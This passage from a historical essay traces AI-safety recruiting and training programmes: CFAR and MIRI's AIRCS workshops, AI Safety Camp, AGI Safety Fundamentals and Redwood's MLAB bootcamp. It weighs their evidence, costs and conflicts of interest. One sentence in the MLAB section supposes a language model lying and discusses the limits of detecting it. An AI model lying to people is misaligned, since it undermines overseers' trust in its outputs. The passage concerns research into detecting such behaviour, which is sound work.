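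Salamon also admitted to having handled the matter badly, and said the clearest case of having "goofed" involved Smith and Galef, who had joined in 2012 intending to create a cause-neutral organisation. Salamon put such lapses down mostly to poor planning, like promising a friend a project by Tuesday and not delivering it, rather than to deviousness. That explanation is only partly convincing, because Salamon had also chosen participants with AI in mind and tried to keep control of CFAR partly for the same reason. But Salamon volunteered the admission in public while trying to win over critics, which is better evidence of good faith than the promises are.

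### Do AI experts need lessons in reasoning?

The new focus was also based on the assumption that people who knew a lot about AI would benefit from CFAR's teaching. One reader doubted this, arguing that such people had already learned a difficult subject and that hands-on experience probably made them less biased about AI than people who only theorise about its safety. The reader suggested that if the field lacks philosophical skill, AI experts could work with philosophers, as doctors do in medical ethics.

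Someone else replied that an intelligent person may hardly ever examine their own thinking, and gave themselves as an example. They had learned a lot of mathematics by being clever and having teachers who pushed them, without ever asking where to direct their curiosity. AI researchers also have a motive to dismiss the risk, since accepting it would mean admitting that their own work might be dangerous. The doubter pointed out that the same argument applies equally to a safety researcher, who has a motive to exaggerate the risk because without it they would be "a nobody working on a non-problem".

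Both motives are plausible, but we can't tell from either who is right about AI. If they justify teaching AI researchers to check their own thinking, they equally justify teaching safety researchers to do so, including the staff of CFAR and MIRI.

Commenters on the announcement also argued about deference. James Miller proposed that the rationality community choose a leader for whom many of its members would make sacrifices, and suggested Yudkowsky as a candidate. Alex Mennen replied that a leader's mistakes would become everyone's, and that outsiders already accused the community of being a personality cult. Mennen's reply got far more votes than the proposal, which Miller took as a sign of strong opposition to the idea. Another reader thought the damage had already happened, since the community treated a few of its writers as almost godlike, and the status gap between those writers and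 other members seemed wider than the gap between professors and students.

### The 2017 alumni survey

CFAR surveyed its alumni about its effects again in 2017. 159 people reported that CFAR had increased their impact on the world, and CFAR judged the impact of about 22 to be very high. If they all came from the 909 workshop alumni CFAR had by that July, about one in six alumni reported an increase, and about one in forty had an impact that CFAR judged very high.

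These figures are more informative than the 13 case studies because they give some idea of how often alumni felt that CFAR had helped. Like the case studies, they rest on people's own estimates, and alumni who had benefited had more reason to reply. The smaller figure also depends on what the judges valued. An organisation that has just committed to AI safety is likely to rate a move into that field highly, even if the person would have done as much good elsewhere.

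### From CFAR for ML to AIRCS

In September 2016, three months before the announcement, CFAR held a workshop for machine-learning researchers called "CFAR for ML". It ran the workshop once, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute and without MIRI's help. Participants went through most of a standard CFAR workshop and then spent an extra day discussing AI alignment.

From February 2018, MIRI and CFAR together ran a larger programme, AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). According to Salamon, there were about nine workshops a year. Each had around 15 participants, compared with 23 at CFAR for ML, so there was more time for one-to-one conversations. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes four-day workshops at a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, on the Californian coast. They were free, and the organisers paid for participants' flights from anywhere in the world.

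This changed the purpose of the workshops. Someone who pays about $4,000 for a reasoning workshop can judge whether it was worth the money, but AIRCS participants were guests of two organisations that wanted more people to work on AI safety, one of which was looking for staff.

MIRI drew participants largely from communities whose ways of thinking seemed suited to the problem. It gave the example of functional programming, which builds software out of mathematical functions. Edward Kmett, who was well known in that community and worked with MIRI, attended eight to ten of the workshops, partly to learn which ways of explaining AI safety and related ideas worked on computer scientists and mathematicians like himself. This is a sensible way to recruit for a particular kind of research, but it favours people who think like those already there, which is close to what the lawyer had feared.

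The share of time spent on AI had grown a good deal since the early workshops, which had at most a class or two on the subject. AIRCS participants discussed forecasts, different views of where the technical problems lie, and possible research directions. Salamon said later workshops gave more time to AI risk, or to the biases that seem to arise when people discuss it.

CFAR was also changing how it taught reasoning. In a later discussion, one supporter agreed that it had mostly moved away from explicit probabilistic forecasting and towards generating hypotheses, noticing confusion, communicating subtle intuitions and "not going insane when thinking about x-risk". The supporter thought alignment researchers needed these skills more than they needed better-calibrated probabilities. CFAR was now doing something like what Vance had advised, and teaching less of the skill that a Brier score measures.

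Salamon took the danger to people's sanity seriously. In CFAR's 2019 public question session, she said that people who start to believe AI could transform or end the world often become more disoriented than people who lose a childhood religion. They may wonder whether they can still spend money on themselves, or whether ordinary morality applies when so much is at stake. Someone might go to the beach with friends because resting to prevent burnout is on their to-do list, and find the friends' conversation meaningless. Salamon considered these fixable errors and saw the workshops as a place to get past them with other people.

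Many participants therefore attended several workshops, returning to their jobs or studies for some months in between. Salamon called this "a slow acculturation process". The months away gave people time to think and to ask the opinion of friends who had never heard the argument. But participants returned each time to the same hosts, and becoming comfortable with an idea can feel much like having checked it. Salamon disliked calling the workshops outreach, though she accepted that they changed people's careers.

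CFAR kept running general workshops alongside AIRCS. Together with alumni events, they took up about 30% of its staff workshop-days over two years. Salamon conceded part of the lawyer's argument when she explained why CFAR kept them. She said it needed to try its techniques on varied, thoughtful people who would say when something seemed a terrible idea, so that it did not fit the techniques too closely to alignment work.

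MSFP was the longer and more mathematical of the joint programmes. The fifth MSFP ran from 9 to 24 August 2019, also at Bodega Bay, for mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers who wanted to make technical progress on alignment. Participants got an overview of CFAR's techniques and a broad introduction to MIRI's perspective on AI safety, and spent several days researching open questions with MIRI staff.

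MSFP's organisers also wanted participants to know the main disagreements among leaders in the field and to be able to evaluate proposals themselves. That is a good aim for anyone who values independent judgment, though participants would learn about the disagreements from one of the parties to them. The announced programme did not include building or training machine-learning systems.

### A workshop that was also a job interview

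Arthur Milchior, a French computer scientist with a background in logic, attended an AIRCS workshop while applying for an internship at MIRI, and later published a long account of it. He had applied after seeing a post by Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI recruiter, that encouraged software engineers interested in effective altruism to apply. He passed an online quiz, had two hour-long calls, and was given a two-day programming task that paid more for two hours than French doctoral students earn in a day. MIRI invited him to California although he had told it early on that he was not convinced the risk was serious.

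At the workshop, participants practised CFAR's techniques on a problem of their own, about either AI or their personal lives. Milchior did not know how to begin on an AI problem, so he chose a personal one. But his biggest personal problem was that he needed a job, and the person helping him with it might later have a say in whether he got one.

The workshop also included circling, a group exercise in which people try to describe what they are feeling at that moment. Milchior understood that he should be as honest as possible, in front of people who were considering him for an internship. On the last day, the staff asked him to fill in a feedback form while he was still waiting for an answer about the internship.

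Milchior found little technical work on alignment. Another participant asked why they were circling when they had only four days and had come to talk about AI. Milchior left without knowing what concrete things a person could do to help, or why the staff thought the risk was so high. When he asked, one person told him fewer than ten breakthroughs separated current AI from human-level AI. A MIRI staff member told him his questions showed he did not really understand the risks.

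One session could have been a good exercise in independent judgment. Shlegeris presented an argument that compared the computing power of brains and computers and concluded that supercomputers would soon be able to simulate all of evolution. He asked participants what was wrong with it. Milchior replied that a simulation would need environments as well as brains. He also had a more basic objection, that someone would still have to write the program and make it work. He kept this to himself, partly because he doubted he could explain it and partly because he thought it would not help him get the job.

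MIRI turned Milchior down half a week after the workshop. Shlegeris replied that he thought Milchior had somewhat misinterpreted what various people said, and that asking for complete honesty was a poor description of circling. But he confirmed that MIRI's decision was based on the workshop. Before the workshop, he had thought Milchior probably knew too little about AI safety to start at MIRI immediately, but had invited him because he considered him very able and thought it might work out. Shlegeris believed he had warned applicants that the arrangement could be awkward, and wished he knew how to do it better. Milchior answered that it would have helped to hear about Shlegeris's doubts before the workshop.

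Salamon pointed out that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting programme for MIRI, and that its organisers hoped participants would go on to various careers in AI safety. She found Milchior's complaints understandable and said that the staff kept making small adjustments in response to feedback. She also corrected Milchior's belief that there was a rule against explaining AI risk to anyone who had not asked to hear about it. Salamon said that this was her own usual practice, with exceptions, and that neither she nor AIRCS required it of anyone else.

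Milchior warned that his rejection had probably influenced his account, which he hoped would read as positive overall. Someone familiar with such events thought the prospect of a job had bothered him more than it would most people, but also that social gatherings affected hiring throughout the Bay Area's rationalist and effective altruist circles. MIRI knew Milchior was a sceptic when it paid for his flight, so it was not simply selecting for agreement. Yet he withheld an objection because the workshop staff could also hire him, even though they kept asking for objections.

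## 2020 to 2026: why the recruiting workshops ended and what CFAR does now

The AIRCS workshops stopped in 2020 and did not resume. CFAR (2019) had reported spending about a third of its staff time on them, and roughly half of their curriculum was rationality. Several largely unrelated things went wrong at almost the same time.

### Why AIRCS ended

The first cause was the pandemic, which made residential workshops impossible in the spring of 2020. CFAR did hardly any work with the public for the next two years.

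That explains the interruption, but AIRCS did not resume once vaccines were available. In October 2021 Salamon said the main reason was that MIRI had discontinued the research programmes it had needed staff for. To recruit for those programmes, MIRI had paid the workshops' direct costs and lent researchers to help run them. Salamon was willing to run something similar with other groups if they would pay for it or lend researchers, but she expected it to have less to do with MIRI.

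Salamon was replying to questions about how closely CFAR and MIRI were connected. One reader had guessed that CFAR was about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI, and she answered that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was. According to a former staff member, most of CFAR's effort between 2015 and 2018 went into things other than recruiting for MIRI, although its staff looked out for people at ordinary workshops who might suit MIRI. CFAR had become more like a recruiter, mainly for MIRI. MIRI then stopped hiring, which could have ended that role however good CFAR's candidates were.

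Open Philanthropy also decided to end its general support for CFAR, which had been about $500,000 a year from 2016 to 2019. At the end of 2019 CFAR had about $1.4 million, counting grants it expected and roughly $215,000 that MIRI owed it for AIRCS and MSFP. It planned to spend about $115,000 a month, so the money would last about a year, short of the eighteen months it normally aimed for.

Open Philanthropy made its last grant to CFAR, of $375,000, in February 2020. It called this an "exit grant" that would provide about a year of operating support. At CFAR's planned rate of spending, the money would have lasted little more than three months, so Open Philanthropy presumably meant one more year of its usual contribution, somewhat reduced. When it described the grant, it gave no reason for ending its support and only repeated its earlier reasons for supporting the workshops.

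The recruiting workshops did not end because of evidence that technical training works better. MIRI had changed its research plans, and Open Philanthropy had not published a complaint about the workshops' results. MATS and ARENA did not exist yet, so nobody could have compared them with AIRCS.

### What Open Philanthropy's survey found

Later in 2020, Open Philanthropy used a survey to learn what had brought people into the work it cared about. Eli Rose ran it with Claire Zabel, who had also investigated CFAR's exit grant. The survey was for people doing or considering longtermist work, which aims to improve the distant future, for instance by reducing the risks from AI and pandemics.

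People could take part by invitation only. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in each field to recommend people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good. It offered $200 for answering questions that took most people about three hours, and 217 of the 242 people it invited replied. Rose and Zabel measured what had helped them in four ways:

| Measure | What it counted |
|---|---|
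| Top factors | The four things in a person's life that had most increased the good they expected to do. They could name anything, including a parent. |
| Mentions | Everything a person brought up in the open questions, however small its effect |
| Impact points | Ratings of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places: 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", with the same numbers below zero for hindrance |
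| Top influences | The three of those 34 that had helped a person most |

If someone chose two ratings for the same organisation, Rose averaged the points. A person who said that CFAR had slightly hindered them and also helped them would contribute (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 point. Rose also calculated weighted versions, which gave more influence to respondents whose careers the advisers thought most valuable.

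Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that seven influences did well on nearly every measure: the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. CFAR, LessWrong and OpenAI made up a second tier, which matched or beat the first on some measures and did worse on others.

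CFAR's best published result was fourth place in the unweighted ranking of top factors, though fewer than 16 of the 217 people had listed it. Open Philanthropy credited CFAR with its main workshops and split any benefit from AIRCS and MSFP equally between CFAR and MIRI, as Salamon had recommended. It did not adjust the scores for the cost of each influence. Yudkowsky's essays, which were free to read, ranked more consistently than the workshops that grew out of them.

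Respondents also reported dislike or harm more often for the ten influences that Rose classed as rationalist than for the other 24, although some of the ten scored very well. The survey probably understates this problem, because anyone whom a workshop had driven away from the field was unlikely to be invited. The invitations may also have favoured CFAR, because its workshops introduced people to the social circles of Open Philanthropy's advisers, who could only recommend people they had heard of.

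The survey is still good evidence that the workshops mattered to some people who later did work the funder valued. It can't show whether technical training would have done more for them. Rose thought most of the effects it recorded happened between 2015 and 2018.

### Salamon's explanation

Salamon's assessment of the workshops was more critical than the survey results. In 2022, in *Comment reply*, she tried to explain why CFAR had made less progress than she had hoped towards an art of rationality that helps people with problems like AI risk. She called her explanation personal guesswork and had not consulted most of her former colleagues about it.

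She mainly suggested that CFAR learned quickly whether its teaching impressed people but hardly ever learned whether it helped them solve anything. A class stayed in the curriculum if the staff found it convincing, the students liked it, and it seemed to change them in ways the staff approved of. Suppose an instructor is working on two classes. Participants applaud the first one the same afternoon. The second might help engineers find faults faster, but checking would take months and might show that it doesn't work. The instructor will tend to spend more and more time on the first class without deciding to.

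Salamon had once hoped that participants' own goals would provide the missing test. But many of them wanted to do well in their careers, speak better in public or get more done, and people can often get signs of progress on such goals by managing other people's impressions or their own feelings. She thought mathematics, programming and woodwork were better tests because they require predicting or building things. She also counted doing science, but only partly counted being regarded as a good scientist.

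Caring about AI safety did not solve the problem either. It was the kind of outside purpose Yudkowsky had said rationalists need, but nobody could tell by the end of a workshop whether a technique had made a catastrophe less likely. The staff could tell whether participants were thinking of changing careers, admired CFAR or seemed likely to defer to MIRI. Salamon made an exception for the programmes that helped with MIRI's research, because some techniques there contributed to actual progress. One was a researchers' version of Focusing, the psychologist Eugene Gendlin's method for putting vague feelings into words.

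Salamon had a particular reason to impress people at AIRCS. MIRI kept much of its research private, so participants could not judge it directly. She wanted them to see how well the staff could think, as indirect evidence that MIRI might be good at research. So she avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks. She offered opinions she could back up, including her guesses at Yudkowsky's views, and often kept her own views to herself when they sounded foolish or contradicted MIRI's. She also chose some of the classes partly to make the staff look competent.

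Salamon, one of the organisers, kept questions to herself because she wanted recruits, at the same workshops where Milchior didn't raise an objection because he wanted a job. This fails her own standard from 2016, that a method should still work when people know about it, because participants would have been less impressed by what she said if they had known she was hiding what she didn't understand.

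She also thought that mistakes in this kind of teaching are unusually hard to correct. A child with an angry parent may resolve never to get angry, and lose touch with a feeling that would have warned them when something was wrong. Adults who change how their own minds work also alter the abilities they would need to notice that the change was a mistake.

Salamon had no data to test any of this, and others at CFAR may remember it differently. But she had designed much of the teaching and was describing her own conduct unfavourably. Her account is strong evidence of what the staff paid attention to, but weaker evidence of how much better the workshops would have been otherwise.

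### The internal double crux exercise

Salamon's clearest example was a technique she had invented herself. Internal double crux applies the idea of double crux to a disagreement within one person, and she took many people through a version about AI risk that lasted around 90 minutes. It went roughly like this:

1. The person asks whether the risk from AI is real, and whether words such as "AI" refer to anything definite.
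2. They separate what they believe in the abstract from what they actually expect to see happen. Someone might accept every step of the argument for AI risk and still plan for retirement as if nothing will change.
3. They hold a conversation between the two sides, so that each can contribute what it knows.
4. They continue until they reach a view that every part of them accepts.

The idea came partly from the way people read mathematics textbooks. A student can check a proof that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² and still not see why it has to be true. A student who keeps asking why eventually pictures a square of dots, which makes the result obvious. Adding three dots around one makes a two-by-two square, adding five more makes a three-by-three square, and each later odd number adds the border that makes the next square.

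The proof has already settled the question before the student tries to feel convinced, so a method that pushes the student towards agreement does no harm. But nothing comparable had settled the question of AI risk. If a person's doubts were correct, a method that tended to overcome them would lead that person into error.

Salamon came to suspect that this often happened. She had developed the exercise to help people think, but she gave it a prominent place at AIRCS and MSFP largely because it often persuaded participants to take AI risk seriously. In hindsight, she guessed that it had let the verbal part of the mind override the nonverbal part, even when the verbal part was wrong. People could use it to talk themselves into things they already had a motive to believe.

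Salamon described one person who had burnt out badly while working on AI safety. After a session of internal double crux with her, the person happily reported no longer being very worried about burning out again. They went back to the work and burnt out again about a year later. Salamon had several similar stories on other subjects.

A few stories can't show how often the exercise misled people, and this one is about whether somebody should return to a job, not whether AI is dangerous. Some participants may have reached a correct view of AI risk the same way. The way Salamon selected the exercise is more worrying than any single case, because teachers who keep whichever exercise produces the most agreement will end up with a persuasive one whether or not the conclusion is true.

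### Replies to Salamon

Several readers thought her account made CFAR sound worse than it was. One thought CFAR had got quite far, and worried that people would remember her account only as an explanation of how it had failed. This reader admired the teaching and thought the workshops benefited most people because they balanced different skills against each other.

The reader gave an example of why balance matters. The planning fallacy makes a project look quicker, and so more attractive, than it is, while people's tendency to undervalue distant rewards makes it look less attractive. These errors can largely cancel out, so a course that corrects only the first could lead students to give up on projects worth doing.

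The same reader blamed part of the trouble on CFAR's surroundings, saying that AI safety provided even less useful feedback than teaching rationality did, and that the San Francisco Bay Area offered large rewards in money and influence to anyone who could spread an idea. The Bay Area might therefore be a poor place to develop better reasoning, even if it badly needed it. A former CFAR staff member added that the project was extremely ambitious and would probably have failed in some way no matter who ran it. Salamon agreed that social forces outside CFAR had held it back, and said she had been trying to describe conditions that would trap other groups too.

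These replies are some evidence that different staff would have had the same problem. They are a weaker defence of rationality-first recruitment, because CFAR had chosen both its work on AI safety and its Bay Area location. The reader found the same lack of feedback that Salamon had described.

### The restart

In 2022, after a break of nearly three years, CFAR announced four workshops near Prague. According to *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop* (Kingsley, 2025), some of its instructors then taught a short programme at a summer camp and enjoyed it enough to plan full workshops again.

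The first took place in California from 5 to 9 November 2025, and the second near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. CFAR kept the old format of four and a half days in a shared house, with about 25 participants and five instructors. It charged $2,000 to people who were under 25 or earned less than $75,000 a year, and up to $5,000 to people with high incomes. The old price of $3,900 equals about $5,500 in 2025 dollars. Participants who decided two weeks later that the workshop had not been worth it could ask for a refund.

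About two-thirds of the classes were old ones, including goal factoring and trigger-action plans. The new third covered subjects such as pride in good workmanship, where people find the energy for difficult work, and keeping a log of moments when their reactions surprise them. Salamon wanted the event to feel like a convention of hobbyists from different schools of thought, who would bring their own ideas. CFAR asked people to call the organisation "a" Center for Applied Rationality instead of "the" Center, until readers pointed out that this was awkward.

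The larger change was in the workshops' purpose. CFAR said it was no longer trying to recruit people for AI safety or persuade them to support it. Salamon wrote that she had been frightened about AI all the time at the old workshops. She had paid most attention to participants who might do good safety work and thought in MIRI-like ways, or who might donate or spread the group's culture, and had been too tired to take much interest in participants' other abilities. She wrote that she could not run those workshops now. Leah, who had taught at CFAR for a year, described the old approach as putting in thoughtful, driven people and getting out possible researchers. That was not why Leah had taken the job, but Leah knew it was why some colleagues had.

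Giving up recruitment left CFAR without its main argument for funding. Most of its donations between 2012 and 2020 had come from people concerned about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help with AI risk in some other way. Many participants had paid the fee because they expected to become better effective altruists. CFAR now employed its instructors only part-time and had no proven way to cover its costs. If the new approach could not pay for itself, Salamon planned to close CFAR rather than return to the old approach.

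The November workshop encouraged her. One instructor reported liking the participants for the first time, instead of feeling at war with them. In the most popular activity, which lasted three and a half hours, participants took turns working for about ten minutes on whatever they chose while a partner helped as directed. Similar sessions at the old workshops had left many people feeling hurried or attacked.

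These are good signs that CFAR had become less domineering, which was Salamon's main worry. But they are reports of how people felt at the time, the kind of feedback she thought had misled CFAR before. She had not solved that problem and asked readers for ideas. CFAR's workshops had too few practical tests like those at the Burning Man festival, where, she noted, people who experiment with their identities also have to repair complicated electronics in a desert and soon find out whether they can.

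### The dispute over duty of care

Duncan Sabien, who had worked at CFAR until 2019 and written its handbook, responded to the 2025 announcement by saying he would strongly discourage friends and family from going. He argued that participants make themselves vulnerable when they spend days in an isolated house questioning their goals and habits, under instructors of clearly higher status. In his experience, some of the staff did not reliably put participants' interests first and had their own, often unstated, agendas, and several of the same people were returning.

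Sabien thought that at least 95% of participants had no such problem. CFAR counted about 1,800 people who had attended its longer events, so by his estimate as many as 90 could have had one. Another commenter asked Sabien to describe specific incidents, because nobody can answer or resolve a general warning. He replied that he was being as specific as he could.

Salamon denied the charge. She said she had felt a duty of care throughout, and had generally told participants when she had AI safety recruitment plans for them. One reader objected that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased than people who don't. Salamon accepted that disclosure did not make her neutral. The mistakes she admitted were about how groups think together, and she suspected the workshops had subtly damaged some people's skills and outlook.

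A former AIRCS staff member supported her. Staff would spend days in personal conversation with someone and then decide fairly quickly, in a meeting, that the person was not good enough for MIRI. This could feel callous, but the staff had discussed the tension openly, and the former staff member knew of nobody they had exploited or treated badly. Most unhappy participants had thought the workshop was a waste of time.

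Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whom the 2015 summer programme had encouraged to start research early, took a position between the two. Benson-Tilsen found CFAR's events very helpful, but thought they had quite often damaged people's thinking because newcomers had too little say in the story the group told about itself.

Outsiders can't check Sabien's accusation without the details. Salamon later admitted that she had valued participants for their usefulness to AI safety, which supports the part of the accusation about competing priorities but does not show that anyone came to harm as a result.

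Readers also asked about mental illness. Salamon knew of two people who had a full manic or psychotic episode at or shortly after a workshop, one of whom had taken cannabis there, and a third who had fallen ill after being accepted but before attending. These numbers are too small to show whether the workshops raise the risk, and CFAR may not have heard of every case. CFAR advised people with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away, or at least to talk to their psychiatrist first.

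After the two pilots, CFAR scheduled another workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area for 30 September to 4 October 2026. The invitation, which did not mention AI, described the workshop as a mini-convention for rationalist hobbyists, with the same mixture of old and new classes.

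## 2018 to 2022: the first programmes that taught AI safety research directly

Direct training began while the recruiting workshops were still running. In April 2018, two months after AIRCS started, volunteers organised AI Safety Camp, where 21 people spent ten days researching AI safety in teams at a hostel in Gran Canaria, Spain.

### AI Safety Camp

The idea for AI Safety Camp came from Linda Linsefors, who wanted to do AI safety research with others and went to an effective altruism conference in London in November 2017 to find them. AI Safety Camp (2018), the organisers' report on the first camp, describes the aim as a clear path, requiring little of experts' time, from being concerned about AI to being an active researcher. The camp was only for people who already accepted the case for alignment research. The organisers thought that trying to convert others was a very different project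 and would mix badly with this one.

The organisers accepted 25 of the 32 applicants, but four of those accepted could not come. Participants proposed topics, formed five teams around the most popular ones, and prepared online for about six weeks so that they would not have to study papers at the camp. Some teams sent their proposals to senior researchers, including Krakovna, who had attended the 2011 rationality camp. The teams presented their ideas on the fourth day on the island and their results on the tenth.

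Two experienced CFAR workshop mentors came to help with personal or team problems, but held only a handful of one-to-one conversations. The programme also borrowed Hamming circles, in which members of a small group take turns getting help with their most important problem. A few participants found the support sessions surprisingly useful. But the sessions took up daytime hours that the teams wanted for research, so the organisers recommended making them optional and moving them to the evening.

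A month later, one team had received funding from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, another was writing a paper, and a third was adding its work to a public collection of simple test environments for AI safety. At least two participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety, and eight more reported greater motivation or confidence. Many of the others were already junior researchers or had decided on their careers before they came. The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 a person, excluding the volunteers' time.

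Later camps moved online and lasted for months. Two reviews tried to work out what they achieved. For *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), an independent alignment researcher interviewed participants and mentors. The researcher had expected the camp to be useful mainly for showing employers what participants could do. After the interviews, the researcher attributed 35% of its value to people testing whether the work suited them, 30% to showing their ability to others, and only 15% to the research itself. Mentors mattered surprisingly little, because few had time to do more than give occasional advice and read the final report.

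In an impact assessment by the consultancy Arb Research, Holton and Yagudin (2024) tried to count the researchers the camp had added to the field. They looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps and found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety only after the camp, not counting their camp project. After excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, they were left with eight who had plausibly changed direction.

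Holton and Yagudin also surveyed former participants, and 24 of them, about a tenth of the total, replied. Four said the camp had been pivotal to their starting alignment research. That is 17% of those who replied, but less than 2% of all participants if it was pivotal for nobody else. Holton and Yagudin estimated that the camp was pivotal for 5 to 10% of participants. With about 100 participants a year and a proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000, they put the cost of each additional researcher at roughly $12,000 to $30,000, with extremes of $6,000 and $60,000.

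The camp had commissioned this assessment, and Arb's directors were former participants. However, Holton, who led the investigation, had expected to find almost nobody whose path had changed and was surprised by the result. The estimate of eight people is a reasonable count, but Holton and Yagudin did not measure the quality of the new researchers' work.

### What had changed by 2022

The first camp had neither large language models nor a large funder, so direct training did not require either. But the models and the funding allowed programmes to train many more people, and to train them as engineers.

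Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. Anyone could download their weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour. A newcomer with a good computer could then experiment on a real language model instead of reasoning about hypothetical ones.

Newcomers also had more research they could try to repeat or extend. Ngo (2021), a reading course curriculum, includes work by Christiano and colleagues (2017) on training AI systems from human preferences and by Stiennon and colleagues (2020) on using human feedback to produce better summaries. It also includes a 2020 article by Olah and colleagues on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. A programmer can start by changing one part of an experiment like these. The curriculum also covers MIRI's approach, but that requires new mathematical frameworks,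 which few people can begin working on within a few weeks.

The number of jobs was growing more slowly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, was hiring engineers by early 2022, and that summer researchers from organisations including OpenAI and the Alignment Research Center mentored MATS fellows. But *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* argued the same year that more organisations needed to hire the talented people the camp had found.

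Funding changed much more. The biggest gift to the first AI Safety Camp was €4,000, and MIRI gave €3,223. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 for the first round of MATS. In April 2022 it gave $1,008,127 for the second round, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, and it then gave $1,538,000 for the third. Someone who paid about $4,000 for a CFAR workshop in 2014 could receive several times that in 2022 to learn alignment research.

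### A reading course that found the candidates

All these programmes needed people who already understood the problem. In November 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a discussion group that read a different paper each time. Newcomers felt lost and left, while experienced members learned little from explaining the basics again. According to EA Cambridge (2021), the local effective altruism group, Richard Ngo offered to put together a structured curriculum instead, which became AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

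After a trial with leaders of local AI safety groups, the organisers opened the course to everyone in May 2021. They expected about 50 applications and received more than 250. Each week that summer, 168 participants read for about two hours and met online for an hour and a half in groups of around five, each with a facilitator. The first half of the seven weeks covered the arguments that advanced AI might be dangerous, and the second half covered proposed solutions. Participants could then spend about ten hours on a project of their own.

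An earlier attempt at such a course, RAISE, had failed. It had tried to write its own teaching materials, while Ngo used existing articles. RAISE's founder compared the two courses and was surprised to find that money and senior staff did not explain their different outcomes.

One former participant noticed that every required text in the revised second week assumed that an advanced AI would pursue large-scale goals. The participant had never thought to question this assumption until an essay by Ngo, in the earlier version of the course, showed that it was not logically necessary. Ngo agreed that the question was important and changed the reading.

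About 120 of the 168 participants attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. Only 83 people completed the feedback form, and on average they reported a 10% increase in their likelihood of pursuing a career in AI safety.

The course's organisers (2024) later followed up on the larger 2022 round, which had admitted 342 people at £440 each. They judged that 18 were already working on AI safety when they applied, and that 123 were about two years later. Of the 105 who had moved into the field, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans, and the organisers believed most of them would not be in AI safety without the course.

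The figure of 20 is a far better guide to the course's effect than the rise from 18 to 123. If the course caused all 20 career changes, it cost about £7,500 per person. However, the organisers were judging their own work, and jobs in the field had become more plentiful in the meantime. The organisers also believed the course had helped the other 85 find suitable work sooner, a smaller benefit that the cost per person leaves out.

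### MLAB and the transformer exercise

The reading course taught people about alignment, but not how to build anything. In November 2021 Redwood and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, announced a bootcamp that would teach this. *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* offered about 20 technically talented effective altruists three weeks of training in January 2022, with free travel, housing and food. Twenty-eight people took part, and they spent about eight hours a day programming in pairs.

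In the second week, participants built BERT and GPT-2 themselves. Both are transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. For GPT-2, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Turn each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called a vector.
2. Write an attention head, the part that lets the model combine information from different words. For each word it calculates three more vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To score an earlier word, it multiplies the current word's query by the earlier word's key, entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in the key. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the values.
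3. Run several heads side by side and combine their results.
4. Add a small ordinary neural network to make a block, and stack several blocks.
5. Load the real GPT-2's weights and check that the model continues a sentence sensibly.

Suppose only two words are available, the sums of products are 2 and 0, and *d* is 4. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 1 and 0. The weight on the first word is *e*¹/(*e*¹ + *e*⁰), or about 0.73, which leaves 0.27 for the second. Someone who forgets to divide will get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The program still runs, but every later step uses the wrong numbers, and the output text is likely to be nonsense.

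The exercise therefore tests whether someone can turn a mathematical description into code and find an error that produces no warning. Loading the real weights makes the test stricter. *Building a transformer from scratch*, a similar challenge for people studying alone, has them train their own model and get results clearly better than random. A model trained with the faulty code might pass that test, because training can partly compensate for the mistake.

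Buck Shlegeris, who had recruited for MIRI through AIRCS, was now at Redwood, and designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the programming school App Academy. When Shlegeris and Nadeau (2022) announced a second MLAB for that August, Shlegeris argued that people learn much faster by building small things than by reading papers or trying to reproduce whole ones, because they find out sooner whether they have got it right. He compared MLAB with App Academy rather than AIRCS, and said he had enjoyed the App Academy course despite having more experience than the other students.

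Salamon later complained that CFAR lacked practical tests. MLAB largely avoided this problem because an instructor could see the same afternoon whether a pair's model worked, however enthusiastic the participants were.

But the feedback is quick because OpenAI had already built GPT-2, so there was a right answer to compare with, which research doesn't have. For example, a graduate of MLAB might write a program to detect when a language model is lying. Even if it runs without errors and reliably picks out a certain pattern in the network, that pattern might come from the topic of the conversation rather than from lying. And if the program does detect lies in GPT-2, it might still be useless on a more capable model. The graduate can't answer either question just by getting the code to work, or show that way that lie detection was the right problem to work on.

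MLAB spent little time on such questions. Participants were surprised by how little the main curriculum covered alignment, although researchers came to answer questions and people discussed the subject casually. Shlegeris's reason was that alignment research on machine-learning systems requires basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general. He also thought the best curriculum for other machine-learning work would not be very different. That is plausible for the engineering, but researchers also need to be able to choose problems, a skill participants had to learn elsewhere.

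Like AIRCS, MLAB was a free course whose hosts were looking for staff. After the first MLAB, Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants, and made an offer to a fourth participant, who took another job. About two-thirds of the participants were students who could not start work immediately, so Redwood made offers to four of the perhaps nine or ten who could. Redwood could judge candidates partly by watching them program, which should have made their opinions about AI matter less than they had at AIRCS. But the hosts were still possible employers, and participants ate lunch in an office that staff from MIRI and Open Philanthropy also used.

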